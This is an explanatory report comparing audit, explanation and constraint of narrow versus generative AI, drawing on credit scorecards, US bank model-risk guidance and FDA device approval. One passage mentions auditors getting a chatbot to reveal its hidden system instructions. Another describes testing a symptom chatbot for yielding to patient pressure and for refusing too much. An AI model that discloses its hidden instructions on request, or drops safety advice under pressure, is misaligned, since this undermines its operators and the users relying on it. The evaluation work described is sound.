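# Why generative model outputs are harder to audit, explain and constrain than those of narrow models

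## Narrow and generative models, and what it means to audit, explain and constrain them

A narrow model does one task. It takes a fixed kind of input and returns one of a small set of outputs, such as "approve" or "decline" for a loan application, or "tumour" or "no tumour" for a scan. A generative model produces new content, such as text, images or computer code. The best-known are language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which write text for almost any purpose. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* that policymakers built their tools for overseeing AI around narrow models, and that several assumptions behind those tools fail for generative models.

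Developers train narrow and generative models differently. For a narrow model, they collect past cases with known answers, such as loan files that record who repaid, and fit the model to reproduce those answers. For a language model, they train the model on a very large body of text to predict each next word. The correct answer is already in the text, so developers don't have to specify what the model is for.

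In this report, an audit is a check of a system's behaviour against a stated standard, made by someone other than the system's developer. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) adds that the process should be systematic and that the auditor should report the result to the people it concerns. An explanation is an account of what in the input or the model produced a given output. It is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output, rather than just sounding plausible. A constraint is any measure meant to keep outputs within set limits.

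### A loan scorecard

The software company MathWorks defines a credit scorecard as a lookup table that assigns points to a borrower's characteristics, which add up to the credit score. The invented scorecard below has three inputs and a maximum of 120 points, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 75.

| Input | Best band | Middle band | Worst band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, past two years | none: 60 | one: 35 | two or more: 10 |
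| Debt payments as a share of income | under 20%: 40 | 20–40%: 25 | over 40%: 5 |
| Time in current job | over 5 years: 20 | 1–5 years: 12 | under 1 year: 4 |

To audit the card, an outsider takes 1,000 past borrowers whose repayment record the lender already has, scores them all and counts. Suppose the count comes out like this:

| | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Card approves | 720 | 40 |
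| Card declines | 130 | 110 |

The card is wrong about 170 people. It rejects 15% of those who repaid and approves 27% of those who defaulted. The auditor can draw up the same table separately for men and women, and a second auditor with the same files will get the same numbers. In real lending the bottom row is hard to fill, because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, but nobody disputes what each cell should count.

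An auditor can answer some questions without sampling. Three inputs with three bands each allow only 27 kinds of applicant, so the auditor can check them all. Twelve pass, and none of those has two or more missed payments, because an applicant with that many can score at most 70. The check covers every possible applicant, so it proves that the card will never pass anyone with two or more missed payments.

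An applicant with one missed payment, debts that take up 45% of her income and three years in her job scores 35 + 5 + 12 = 52, and the lender refuses her. Compared with the maximum score, she lost 35 points on debt, 25 on the missed payment and 8 on the job. Real refusal letters often give reasons in this form. According to *Credit Score Reason Codes*, an article on Credit.com, the codes that come with a score begin with the factor that lost the most points. For the invented card, such a list is faithful because the points alone determine the decision. The table also shows what would help her. With debts at 30% of income she would score 72 and still be refused, but with debts below 20% she would score 87.

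The constraint is a minimum score of 75, checked with one comparison at the end of the calculation. Freedom Credit Union's *FAQs About FICO Scores* call this number the score cutoff and note that it varies by lender. The lender rejects every applicant who scores below it. A lender that wants to take less risk can raise the cutoff to 85 overnight without changing anything else.

### How a language model produces text

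A language model works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The next word is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. If the draw gives "all", the following word is "the" with probability 0.77, so the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The probability of a whole text is the product of all such steps:

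P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The model produces a raw score u for each token. The software divides each score by the temperature τ and then converts the results into probabilities, so token i has probability exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ), where the sum is over all tokens. In the textbook's example, "all" has probability 0.44 at temperature 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1, while at temperature 100 the four words are almost equally likely. At temperature 0 the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should always give the same text.

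In practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test in which an open model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The differences came from the load on the server, which processes many users' requests in one batch. The size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding, and a small rounding difference can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. Fixing the order made all 1,000 responses identical, though in a separate speed test it raised the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

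Other tests at temperature 0 found that repeatability varied widely. On financial tasks, *LLM Output Drift* (2025) measured 100% consistency for the small model Granite-3-8B and 12.5% for the larger GPT-OSS-120B. It attributes the low figure to the model's architecture, but after the Feynman experiment the servers seem a more likely cause. Either way, the fix has to come from whoever runs the servers, which is usually not an outside auditor.

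Even if a generative model's outputs were repeatable, the number of possible answers would still make them hard to audit. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 100-token answer can take 100,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰ forms, while the scorecard has only two possible outputs. Nearly all of the 10⁵⁰⁰ strings are gibberish, but even if only two tokens made sense at each position, there would be 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁰, possible answers. An auditor can read through 27 applicants but not through that many answers.

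### The same loan, put to a chatbot

Suppose the refused applicant opens her bank's chatbot, describes her missed payment, her debts and her job, and asks whether she can have a loan. The chatbot might advise her to pay off her card first. If it were run again on the same message, it might suggest a smaller loan and list the documents to bring, and on a third run it might write a friendly paragraph that doesn't answer her question.

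Most of this fits no row of the error table. "It may be hard to qualify now, but a smaller loan is worth considering" is neither an approval nor a refusal. Later events won't settle whether it was right either, because an applicant who takes the smaller loan and repays it might have repaid the larger one too. An auditor can get the two rows back by asking a narrower question. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) did this by asking a language model for mortgage decisions. It compared the model's raw scores for two answer tokens, treated the gap as the model's confidence, and tested whether decisions and confidence differed between applicants with Black-sounding and White-sounding names at the same level of credit score. This is a sound way to measure bias in a forced choice, but the bank's customers get paragraphs, and a paragraph can discourage one applicant more than another even when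 the model's scores for both are the same.

The chatbot's answer is also harder to explain, because there are no points to subtract. The applicant can ask the chatbot for its reason, but it generates that reply by the same token-by-token sampling, and nothing ensures that the reply reflects what produced the first answer.

Even a true reason may not tell an applicant enough to overcome a refusal. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, had 20 language models explain refusals under seven sets of exact rules, covering food assistance, public housing, student aid and access to software. In one public-housing case, a family had assets above the limit and also owned a suitable home, and either fact was enough to bar them. The model's explanation mentioned only the assets, so a family that acted on it would be refused again. Among refusals with several causes, 37% of the explanations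 that fully covered one true reason left the applicant refused whatever they changed about the facts cited. The strongest models did far better, citing enough for a fix in 92% to 99% of cases. The loan applicant could have the same problem if someone told her, truthfully, that her debts were too high. She might cut them to 30% of income and still miss by three points. Arunkumar V could detect such failures by computing with the rules, but there are no such rules behind a chatbot's own opinion of a loan.

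A cutoff needs a number, and the chatbot's reply contains none. The bank can instruct the chatbot never to promise a loan, but this only makes a promise less likely. A filter that catches "you are approved" can miss "I see no obstacle". Blocking tokens during generation can guarantee the form of an answer but not its truth. It is probably sensible to let the scorecard decide and have the chatbot report the result. The cutoff then applies to the decision again, but the rest of the chatbot's reply is as hard to constrain as before.

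### Four properties that usually come together

Deployed language models tend to have free-form output, no single purpose, a very large size and an outside provider that controls them. Each of these properties causes different difficulties, so removing one doesn't resolve the difficulties caused by the others, though people often treat them all as a single "problem with AI".

The error table stops working when a model's output is free-form. An auditor would have this problem even with a tiny model that ran on the bank's own computer and wrote only refusal letters, but not with a huge chatbot that could only answer A or B.

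Generative models have no single purpose, so it is hard to say what an audit should measure. With a narrow model, as Wang, Selbst and colleagues point out, the task determines the target and the range of inputs, and different evaluators can reproduce each other's results. The same language model can write children's stories, where the worry is unsuitable content, draft contracts, where it is invented facts, and produce software, where it is security holes. Evaluators fall back on testing general abilities such as reasoning, which are often only weakly linked to any particular job. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) also traces vague targets such as "general intelligence" to open-ended design. A bank can narrow the audit somewhat by testing only loan questions, but its customers will type whatever they like.

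Large models are hard to explain because nobody can follow billions of parameters by eye. But narrow models can be opaque too. A deep image classifier that labels scans has no column of points lost, and Mökander and colleagues grant that the challenges of language models are not necessarily distinct from those of other deep-learning systems. Credit scoring has also moved beyond simple scorecards. According to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), models that combine many decision trees now dominate the field's benchmarks. Lenders commonly explain such models after the fact with methods such as Shapley values, which *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) describes as a response to the models' opacity. But an opaque narrow model still returns approve or decline, so the error table and the cutoff still work on it. Large models are also expensive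 to test. Weidinger and colleagues report that running HELM, a broad set of tests, once on 30 language models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of chip time for the open ones. Older language benchmarks ran on a laptop in a few hours.

Control by an outside provider limits what the bank and its auditor can see or keep unchanged. The maker of a narrow model often works alongside the customer and knows the intended use, whereas the maker of a general model cannot foresee most uses. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025), note that outside auditors may be unable to use a program to query a chatbot. They must then type questions by hand, or get the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions and build a copy on a publicly available model. Narrow models can also be under outside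 control, since lenders buy credit scores that other companies develop. A bank can avoid this control by running an open model on its own machines, but it still has to deal with the other three properties.

### The served system

The applicant interacts with a served system, which combines the model with the bank's instructions, a search over the bank's documents, filters and settings. She cannot see some of these layers. Jurafsky and Martin describe the system prompt, a text that the software silently places before the user's input; the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was 1,700 words long.

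Auditors have mostly tested models through the API, the connection for programmers, because it is cheaper. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts through the API and the chat page for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and repeated runs agreed 2.1 points more often. The systems also ranked differently, with an average correlation of only 0.52 between the two rankings. When the researchers added publicly circulated versions of the companies' system prompts to the API requests, consistency came close to that of the chat page, but the typical accuracy gap for the models concerned fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. The researchers could not confirm that both routes led to the same version of each model,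 so part of the gap may come from different models. This hardly matters to an auditor, because either way the API score does not measure the product that customers use.

There is also no standard correction for the difference between API and chat-page results. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 20-turn conversations in which a simulated user drifted into delusion or conspiracy theories. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the chat page, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction. The exact ratios are uncertain because the study used only 14 scenarios per condition and its human graders agreed only moderately, but the researchers found the GPT-4o gap whichever grader's marks they used.

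Mökander and colleagues propose separate audits of the company that makes a model, of the model before release, and of each application that others build on it. Much can go wrong with the bank's chatbot at the application level. If the document search supplies last year's leaflet, even an excellent model will quote last year's interest rate. If the bank's instructions forbid any discussion of refusals, the chatbot won't tell the applicant why she was refused.

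## Validating models in banks: the 2026 US guidance that leaves generative AI out

US banks check their own models in a process called validation, which is much like the scorecard audit. From 2011 they followed SR 11-7, guidance issued jointly by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. In April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with guidance that covers credit scores and other narrow models but excludes generative models.

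### What validation involves

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defined a model as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into "quantitative estimates". The inputs could be qualitative, such as an expert's opinion of a company's managers, as long as the output was quantitative.

Validators start with a model's conceptual soundness, meaning the quality of its design. They ask why the developers chose its variables, whether the data resemble the bank's own customers, and whether a small change in an input produces a reasonably small change in the output. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened. Ongoing monitoring lasts as long as the bank uses the model, because a model that works now may fail when the customers or the economy change. The 2011 text called for a review of every model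 at least once a year.

Validators generally work for the bank, but they shouldn't have built the model or have a stake in its approval. The regulators wanted "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. Someone whose bonus depends on the launch date, for example, isn't objective. The OCC (2011) also told banks to reject a model if its faults were too severe to fix.

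### A back-test of a default model

A back-test is a form of outcomes analysis. The bank compares the model's forecasts with actual results for a period that the developers didn't use to build the model. In the invented example below, a model sorted 10,000 one-year loans into three bands and predicted a default rate for each band.

| Band | Loans | Predicted rate | Expected defaults | 95% range | Observed defaults |
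|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 1% | 40 | 28–52 | 44 |
| B | 4,000 | 3% | 120 | 99–141 | 131 |
| C | 2,000 | 10% | 200 | 174–226 | 262 |

The range allows for chance variation. If n borrowers default independently, each with probability p, the expected number of defaults is np and the standard deviation is √(np(1 − p)). About 95% of results should fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the expected number. For band C, the standard deviation is √(2,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 13.4, so 262 defaults is 4.6 standard deviations above the expected 200. Bands A and B are within their ranges.

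The validator must now find out why band C had more defaults than predicted. A recession hits many borrowers at once, so their defaults aren't independent. The true ranges are therefore wider than the table suggests, and a bad year may explain part of the excess. But suppose most of the extra defaults came from variable-rate loans, and the model doesn't use loan type. The developers can then add it, and the bank can compare the old and new versions on later results.

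How much the error matters depends on how the bank uses the model. The observed default rates were 1.1%, 3.3% and 13.1%, so the model still ranked the bands correctly. A bank that only wants to know which borrowers to call first could accept the error, but one that sets interest rates from the forecasts would charge band C too little. Back-tests are slow when loans run for decades, so in 2011 the OCC recommended adding early-warning measures soon after launch while still doing the long back-test.

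### The same steps on a model that summarises customer files

Now suppose the bank buys access to a language model and uses it to summarize each customer's file of account history, letters and phone call notes in one page for a loan officer.

A validator can ask the developers of the model that predicts defaults why it uses debts but not job titles. Nobody chose variables for the language model, so there is no such choice to explain. *Responsible Innovation* (2025), a paper on language models in finance, notes that banks can typically see little of the inner workings or training data of third-party pretrained models.

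In 2011 the regulators already expected banks to validate models they bought, to demand development evidence and test results from the vendor, and to plan for the vendor withdrawing the product. If the vendor kept the code secret, they expected banks to rely more on benchmarking against other models and on sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs slightly and watching the output.

Neither substitute works as well on summaries. In the default model, a validator can raise a borrower's debts from 30% to 31% of income and see how far the forecast moves. Deleting the word "not" from a letter in a customer file can reverse the letter's meaning, while rewriting the whole letter in plainer English may change nothing of substance. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) point out in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* that there is no universal way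 to measure the distance in meaning between two prompts. Benchmarking has the same difficulty with outputs. Default forecasts of 4% and 7% differ by three percentage points, but two good summaries of the same file may not share a sentence.

Generative AI weakens outcomes analysis more than any other part of validation. Suppose a summary reads, "The customer fell behind after losing her job in March and has since caught up." A reviewer can check that against the file, but, as with the chatbot's loan advice, later events won't show whether it was right. Omissions are even harder to judge, because one loan officer will want to know about an old dispute over fees and another will consider it clutter.

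The bank can still count errors of a kind it defines in advance. If reviewers compare 300 summaries with the files and find no invented facts, the bank can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of all summaries contain one. At a rate of 1%, a sample of 300 would contain no invented facts only about one time in 20 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). With 50,000 summaries a year, that still allows up to 500 with an invented fact. The estimate is useful, but it applies only to the errors the reviewers looked for and to files like the ones they read.

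In 2011, the OCC told banks to track overrides as part of ongoing monitoring. An override occurs when staff ignore, alter or reverse a model's output, and frequent overrides often mean the model needs revision. Overrides of a credit score are easy to record because the officer approves a loan that the score indicated should be refused. An officer who distrusts a generated summary may just open the file without recording an override, and one who trusts a wrong summary leaves no override to record. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) adds that the 2011 approach largely assumes a validated model will produce stable, auditable outputs between reviews. A vendor can break this assumption by updating its language model, even if the bank changes nothing.

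Effective challenge carries over best to generative models because it depends on people. An independent reviewer can read a file and its summary and object to what is missing. But the bank bought the model so that its staff wouldn't have to read the files, and at 20 minutes each, the 300 checks above take 100 hours.

### How far the tests can be adapted

Banks can do some of this work now by adapting an existing framework. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025) applies the 2011 framework to generative models. It treats prompt design as part of the model's specification, so validators review it when they assess conceptual soundness. Its outcomes analysis covers false statements as well as text that is complete, relevant and correct but breaks the norms of acceptable language.

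Garcia-Lorite and Merino, who work at a Spanish bank and a Spanish insurer, repeatedly asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to classify a borrower's risk, a question with a known answer. The borrower earned €60,000 a year, paid €24,000 of it towards debts and had missed no payments. The prompt included the classification rules, under which debt payments of 30% to 50% of income meant medium risk. The borrower was at 40%, so the correct answer was "medium". They tested five wordings of the question, 100 times each at three temperatures.

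The results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, and the model's error was to classify the risk as "high". Asking it to review the debt ratio didn't reliably help and sometimes made the results worse. When the prompt asked for an explanation after the classification, some responses began with "high risk", worked through the figures and ended with "medium risk". Those responses are wrong if only the first classification counts, but if the whole response counts, that wording was 100% correct. So even with a known answer, the measured error rate depended on how the text was read. The model is small, and stronger models would probably do better on such an easy question, but a validator would still have to decide which part of their responses to count.

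The same method can help with monitoring. Garcia-Lorite and Merino sort the answers into categories and compare the categories' shares at two dates using total variation distance, D = ½ Σ|pᵢ − qᵢ|, where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of category i at the first and second dates. If the model answered "medium" in 95% of runs in January and 80% in June, and "high" in the rest, then D = ½(0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15. A bank can calculate this without access to the model's internals. But a page of prose has no obvious categories, so the bank would have to invent some before it could use the method on customer summaries.

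They also measured how well an instruction constrains a model. Asked for the best album ever, the model named *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 82% to 90% of runs, depending on the temperature. After the user said they disliked that album, the share fell to zero at a temperature of 0.8, but at 1.3 and 2.0 the model still named it in 2 runs out of 50. Those are high settings for a bank, but the zero at 0.8 comes from only 50 runs, so it can't show that the instruction always works.

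### The guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 text with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2. They kept conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis, monitoring and effective challenge, but dropped the annual review and let the timing vary with the model. They also accepted that for some models, interpretability measures or benchmarking may be more practical than evaluating the theory. They acknowledged that a bank may never see a vendor model's code, data or method, but said the principles still apply.

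The guidance now defines a model as a "complex" method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce "quantitative estimates". This excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software that doesn't apply such theories. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models.

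The guidance is not binding, and a bank that departs from it will not face supervisory criticism for doing so. The agencies can still act against violations of law, or unsafe practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. In a news release the same day, the OCC (2026) linked the change to its wider effort to "reduce unnecessary burden".

In footnote 3, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models from the guidance because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving." Agentic models take actions, such as starting a payment, as well as writing text. The footnote leaves each bank to decide on controls for these tools through its own risk management. AI that is neither generative nor agentic stays in scope, so a neural network that predicts defaults needs validation like any other model.

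### What the exclusion implies about validation

The agencies said they left generative AI out because it is novel and changing rapidly. They did not say that validation fails on generative models, so the footnote does not support that claim.

Other evidence gives that inference reasonable support. A page of prose isn't a quantitative estimate, so the file summariser would probably fall outside the definition even without the footnote. It would probably have fallen outside the 2011 definition too, although the regulators said then that qualitative approaches outside the guidance still needed a rigorous control process. The OCC's spring 2026 risk report, quoted by the law firm Goodwin in *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), listed "lack of explainability" and "validation challenges where industry approaches are evolving" among the challenges of advanced AI.

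The footnote excludes generative models whatever they produce, which counts against the inference. A bank could ask a language model for every applicant's probability of default, store the numbers and run the back-test above unchanged. Those outputs would be as testable as a credit score, yet the model would still be out of scope. The UK and Canada did not draw the same line. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), the UK's principles apply to all models that inform business decisions, including AI and machine learning, and Canada's guideline, which takes effect in May 2027, explicitly covers both. The US exclusion looks more like a decision to wait than a finding about what banks can test.

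### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, gives the agency's examiners a framework for reviewing how banks use AI. Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for everything it previously called artificial intelligence, including ordinary bank chatbots. Because the April guidance already covers other models, the OCC describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic systems. Staff prepared it with the help of AI, and a human reviewed and approved the text.

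Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow. Examiners can give more weight to what a system can do by itself and how closely people watch it than to how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

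Although the file summariser looks harmless by that standard because it only drafts, the bank would have to classify it by how staff actually use it. If an officer decides 40 applications a day from the summaries alone, a missing sentence can lead the officer to refuse a customer a loan, and the officer's approval is a weak safeguard.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the controls in more detail:

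- **Testing:** its range, rigour, frequency and independence may depend on how material the use is. Some principles of model risk management "may be instructive", but banks may adapt them to systems that give varying answers or that a third party keeps updating.
- **Monitoring:** banks may set thresholds according to the consequences and the variation they expect. They may track rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance.
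- **Documentation:** a bank may record what a system is and isn't designed to do, who can use it, what data it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it.

Attention to rare events suits language models because their answers can be good on average but occasionally badly wrong. However, as the 300 clean summaries show, a bank can learn little about rare errors from a modest sample. Judging the consequences of errors helps a bank decide where to spend its effort, but to know whether that effort is enough, it still needs some estimate of how often the system fails.

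The OCC's document uses the verb "may" throughout. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that it sets no expectations for banks and that the OCC doesn't expect them to assess themselves against it. Any legal duties still apply, including the duty to tell borrowers why they were refused.

### A gap or useful flexibility

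Banks and commentators partly agree about the exclusion. An opinion piece in the trade newspaper American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, grants that rigid use of the 2011 text on language models created uncertainty and slowed careful deployment. It criticizes the agencies for removing an ill-fitting framework without replacing it. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests its generative AI and who challenges the results, and the bank has to work out for itself what a good answer is. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, accepts that fast progress makes definitive guidance impractical but holds that banks must still face the risks.

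The American Banker piece overstates a finding by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. It cites the GAO as having found that SR 11-7 carried "full supervisory expectation" whatever its label. In *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Supervision and Regulation Letter 11-7* (2019), the GAO accepted that the letter was non-binding but concluded that it still counted as a rule that the Federal Reserve had to submit to Congress. The GAO did find that the letter had a substantial impact on banks, so leaving a technology out of such guidance can matter even when the guidance is non-binding.

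On the other side, the American Bankers Association, a trade group, welcomed the room for responsible innovation. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have some of the tools they need. This view has some merit, because a fixed list of language model tests from 2023 would be badly out of date, and a bank with a strong validation team can design better ones for its own uses. A small bank that buys a finished chatbot from a vendor benefits less from the freedom to choose its own tests, because it may lack both the staff to design them and the access to run them. In September 2026, federal regulators asked for comments on new guidance for third-party risk, and in November they extended the deadline.

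State regulators may be the first to raise AI with small banks. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the agencies' umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use.

The OCC's April bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), announced that the three federal agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative AI. Such a request imposes no rules but collects views before the agencies decide whether to act. It was still only a plan in June, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, and the agencies had apparently not issued it by early December 2026.

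## Approving medical devices whose possible outputs cannot all be tested

A US bank can start using a model before examiners review it. Unless a medical device is low-risk, its maker usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it, so someone has to decide in advance how much testing is enough. Most AI devices go through a process called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

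By September 2026 the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, and a government spokesperson told the trade publication MedTech Dive that none was generative. The agency had published its first detailed ideas for assessing generative devices that August.

### How a detector passes

A hypothetical program checks chest X-rays for collapsed lungs and either flags an image or doesn't. Its maker collects 1,000 X-rays from several hospitals, and a group of radiologists determines which patients had a collapsed lung.

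| | Collapsed lung | No collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|
| Program flags | 184 | 40 |
| Program doesn't flag | 16 | 760 |

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients the program flags, here 184 of 200, or 92%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag, here 760 of 800, or 95%. Another 1,000 X-rays would give slightly different figures, so the maker reports a 95% confidence interval for each, using p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The intervals are 88% to 96% for sensitivity and 93.5% to 96.5% for specificity.

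Suppose the maker had committed before the test to a sensitivity interval entirely above 85%. The program would pass. If the sample had included only 50 sick patients and the program had caught 46 of them, sensitivity would still be 92%, but the interval would start at 84% and the program would fail.

A hospital can use these figures to predict its own results. If 2% of its patients have a collapsed lung, 10,000 X-rays will produce about 184 correct flags and 490 false alarms, so roughly one flag in four will be correct. Its radiologists can then decide whether that is accurate enough.

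A device that contains a large general model can still be tested this way. In September 2026 the FDA cleared a chest X-ray detector built on a foundation model, a broadly trained model that developers adapt to many tasks. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes a product that detects suspected abnormalities and marks where they are. A tester can compare these marks with a radiologist's.

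### What changes when the device holds a conversation

The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a background paper for an advisory committee, describes non-generative models as generally reproducible even when nobody can fully explain them. A generative device, such as a chatbot that advises patients about their symptoms, may not be reproducible, and a patient can type in a combination of facts that never came up during development. The FDA also worried that if the limits of a chatbot's output are unclear, so is its intended use, the stated purpose on which the agency bases a device's risk class.

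By 2026 the FDA doubted that the kind of test used for the detector would work for generative devices, whose range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

Conversation adds a separate difficulty, because a patient's second message depends on the chatbot's first reply. Transcripts of patients talking to a nurse, or to last year's chatbot, therefore don't contain the messages that the new chatbot would have received. The maker of a program that reads X-rays can test it on a stored collection, because an X-ray is the same whichever program reads it.

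### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose the maker gets round this by having people play patients in 3,000 test conversations, and clinicians who read the conversations find no missed emergencies. The calculation used for the bank's 300 clean summaries also applies here. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 clean tests, the maker can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A single failure would raise that limit to about 0.16%.

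A miss rate of one in 1,000 could still mean 1,000 missed emergencies over a million conversations a year. To bring the upper limit on that rate down to one in 100,000, the maker would need 300,000 tests with no missed emergencies. At five minutes per test, clinicians would need 25,000 hours to read them.

As with the summaries, the limit holds only for cases drawn the same way as the tests. Suppose the testers wrote every test in clear English, but 5% of real patients mix two languages. If the chatbot fails 20% of those patients, it fails in at least 1% of all conversations, ten times the supposed maximum, and the 3,000 tests would not reveal this. The limit is also much higher for small groups that the tests do include. If 30 of the test conversations involved pregnant patients, the limit on the failure rate for those patients is about 10%.

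Repeated tests can also mislead. A maker could run 100 situations 30 times each and report 3,000 clean results. But if failures depend mostly on the situation, the maker has effectively tested only 100 cases, and the upper limit on the failure rate is closer to 3%.

A detector can also be given unfamiliar images, for instance when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine. But the detector's maker can list the machines on the market and collect images from each. No such list exists of the ways people might describe chest pain to a generative model.

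### The discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. It is neither guidance nor draft guidance. The FDA states that the paper changes no policy and sets no expectations for evidence, and the agency leaves open whether existing law would allow the approaches the paper describes.

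The paper starts with a way of ranking risk on two axes. One is how independently the software acts, from giving neutral information, through telling someone what to do and acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other is how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an account by a consultancy for device makers, gives several of the FDA's examples:

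| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Informs or advises | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether to go to hospital with chest pain |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts orders for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke |

A maker couldn't lower its product's rating by adding "talk to your doctor" to firm advice. Software for patients might get a higher rating than the same software for clinicians, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. The FDA would also judge whole conversations, since a chat can begin with general facts and end with instructions to the patient.

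The scheme is sensible but incomplete, because makers can't yet use it to work out what evidence to collect. The law firm Covington's alert *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA doesn't specify a level of evidence for any region of the grid or relate the grid to its three existing device classes. The discussion paper also doesn't settle which health software counts as a device.

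### Testing competence

To assess devices before release, the FDA is considering an approach loosely modelled on how the medical profession trains and licenses doctors. Examiners don't test a doctor on every possible case, and the agency reasons that nobody can test a device that accepts free text that way either. The maker would first test the device's abilities outside the clinic, which the FDA calls benchmarking, and then confirm the results under more realistic conditions.

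The FDA lists ten areas for benchmarking, and a maker would choose among them according to the device's purpose and risk. For the symptom chatbot, testers could count how many messages it takes to send someone with a likely heart attack to hospital, and see whether it drops that advice when the patient insists the pain is only heartburn. They could check that it asks for missing facts, adjusts a dose to a child's weight and indicates uncertainty where the evidence is contested. They could reword the same question or put it in dialect. They would also try to get the chatbot to act outside its intended purpose. They would count both refusing too much and sending everyone to the emergency department as faults.

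The FDA wants these tests run on the finished product as patients will use it, not on the foundation model alone, because results from a model's API can differ from those on its chat page. Device makers would set the passing scores before testing. Graders, whether people or language models, would score free-text outputs against lists of criteria and would have to be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer.

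Clinical confirmation could take five forms, in rising order of rigour and of exposure for patients:

1. The maker runs the device on stored inputs from real patients.
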